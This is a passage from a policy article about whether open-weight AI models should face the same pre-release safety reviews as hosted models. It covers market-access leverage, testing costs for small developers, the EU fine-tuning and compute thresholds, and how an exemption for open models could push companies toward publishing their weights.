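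Once an open model's weights are released, a government can test it without the developer's help. Conditional market access therefore works best when a developer refuses to cooperate. American examiners could download the model, test it, and forbid American hosts and businesses to use it if it failed. This would partly protect the American market but couldn't prevent the release.

The threat of losing American customers might persuade some developers to cooperate earlier. MacCarthy thinks the United States gives away this leverage by exempting open models, and would have more influence in its AI talks with China if every model had to comply. The threat is more credible against a company that can earn money from American hosts, as Moonshot can under its licence, than against one that publishes a model for prestige. Just Security ultimately prefers a neutral international agency whose results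 every government accepts, which would also make it harder for American officials to use safety tests as an excuse for protectionism.

Exempting open models from testing would leave foreign developers with no requirement to refuse, but it could also help them compete. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost, which is probably not what they want".

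### Costs for small teams

A test that imitates a well-funded attacker can be expensive. If it cost $3 million, it would be a small addition to a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but it would add 30% to the cost of a $10 million model. A university team might be unable to pay for it. Staged release also adds expense, because a team that planned only to upload its weights would first have to pay to host the model.

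Examiners could start with a cheap test of dangerous abilities and continue only if a model came close to a danger level. Government testing, as in the SAFE draft, would move much of the cost to taxpayers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has instead proposed an industry body modelled on the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Developers of open models might reasonably worry if competitors with closed models controlled the new body.

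Nobody could test every modified version of an open model. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's responsibilities only if the changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Almost everyone who fine-tunes a model falls below that threshold, including people who train it not to refuse requests, so testers of the original model have to anticipate these changes.

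Thresholds protect small teams more simply, but they miss small models that turn out to be dangerous. By the rule of thumb for training computation, a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, would need about 208 trillion tokens of text to reach the EU threshold and ten times as many to reach FRONTIER's. Few developers would train such a small model on that much text, so one that became good at biology would probably still fall below both thresholds. The Commission can designate individual models, which is a useful safeguard if it learns about them in time.

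### The incentive to publish

An exemption for open models rewards a developer for choosing the kind of release that nobody can undo. How often this would change a company's decision depends on the money. If only hosted models face a review, a company that cares only about profit will publish when:

profit from publishing > profit from keeping the model closed − cost of the review

Suppose a company expects to earn $100 million by keeping a model closed and $90 million by publishing it and selling related services. Without a review, it keeps the model closed. If only closed models must be reviewed, and the review and the delay it causes cost $15 million, staying closed is worth only $85 million, so the company publishes. But if publishing would earn it only $50 million, it keeps the model closed even with the review.

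The exemption is unlikely to make Anthropic publish Fable, because its main business is selling access to its models. It might influence a company like Meta, which earns most of its money elsewhere, or a startup that hopes to become known through a free model. Nobody has shown that the August framework led any company to publish a model, and Meta has released open models for years for other reasons.

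Companies could also claim an exemption for open models before publishing the weights. Kimi K3, for example, was available only as a hosted model for 11 days. A developer could promise to release the weights, sell access without a review in the meantime, and then decide not to release them. Regulators could prevent this by treating every model as closed until its weights are public, but the model would then need a review before it became open.

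If open and closed models face the same tests, a developer can't avoid review by publishing a model's weights. Equal testing may even encourage developers to keep models closed, because a model that fails without safeguards could still pass as a hosted product. Staged release has a similar effect if the hosted stage makes money and the developer sees little reason to go on to release the weights. Market access rules favor neither kind of model if they apply equally to both.

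Exempting small developers from review, whether or not they publish their weights, would protect competition without favoring those that do. Meta would face a review for both versions of Muse Spark, while a university could publish a modest model without one. The exemption would need to be based on spending or the model's abilities rather than revenue, since a company that gives its model away may have little revenue.
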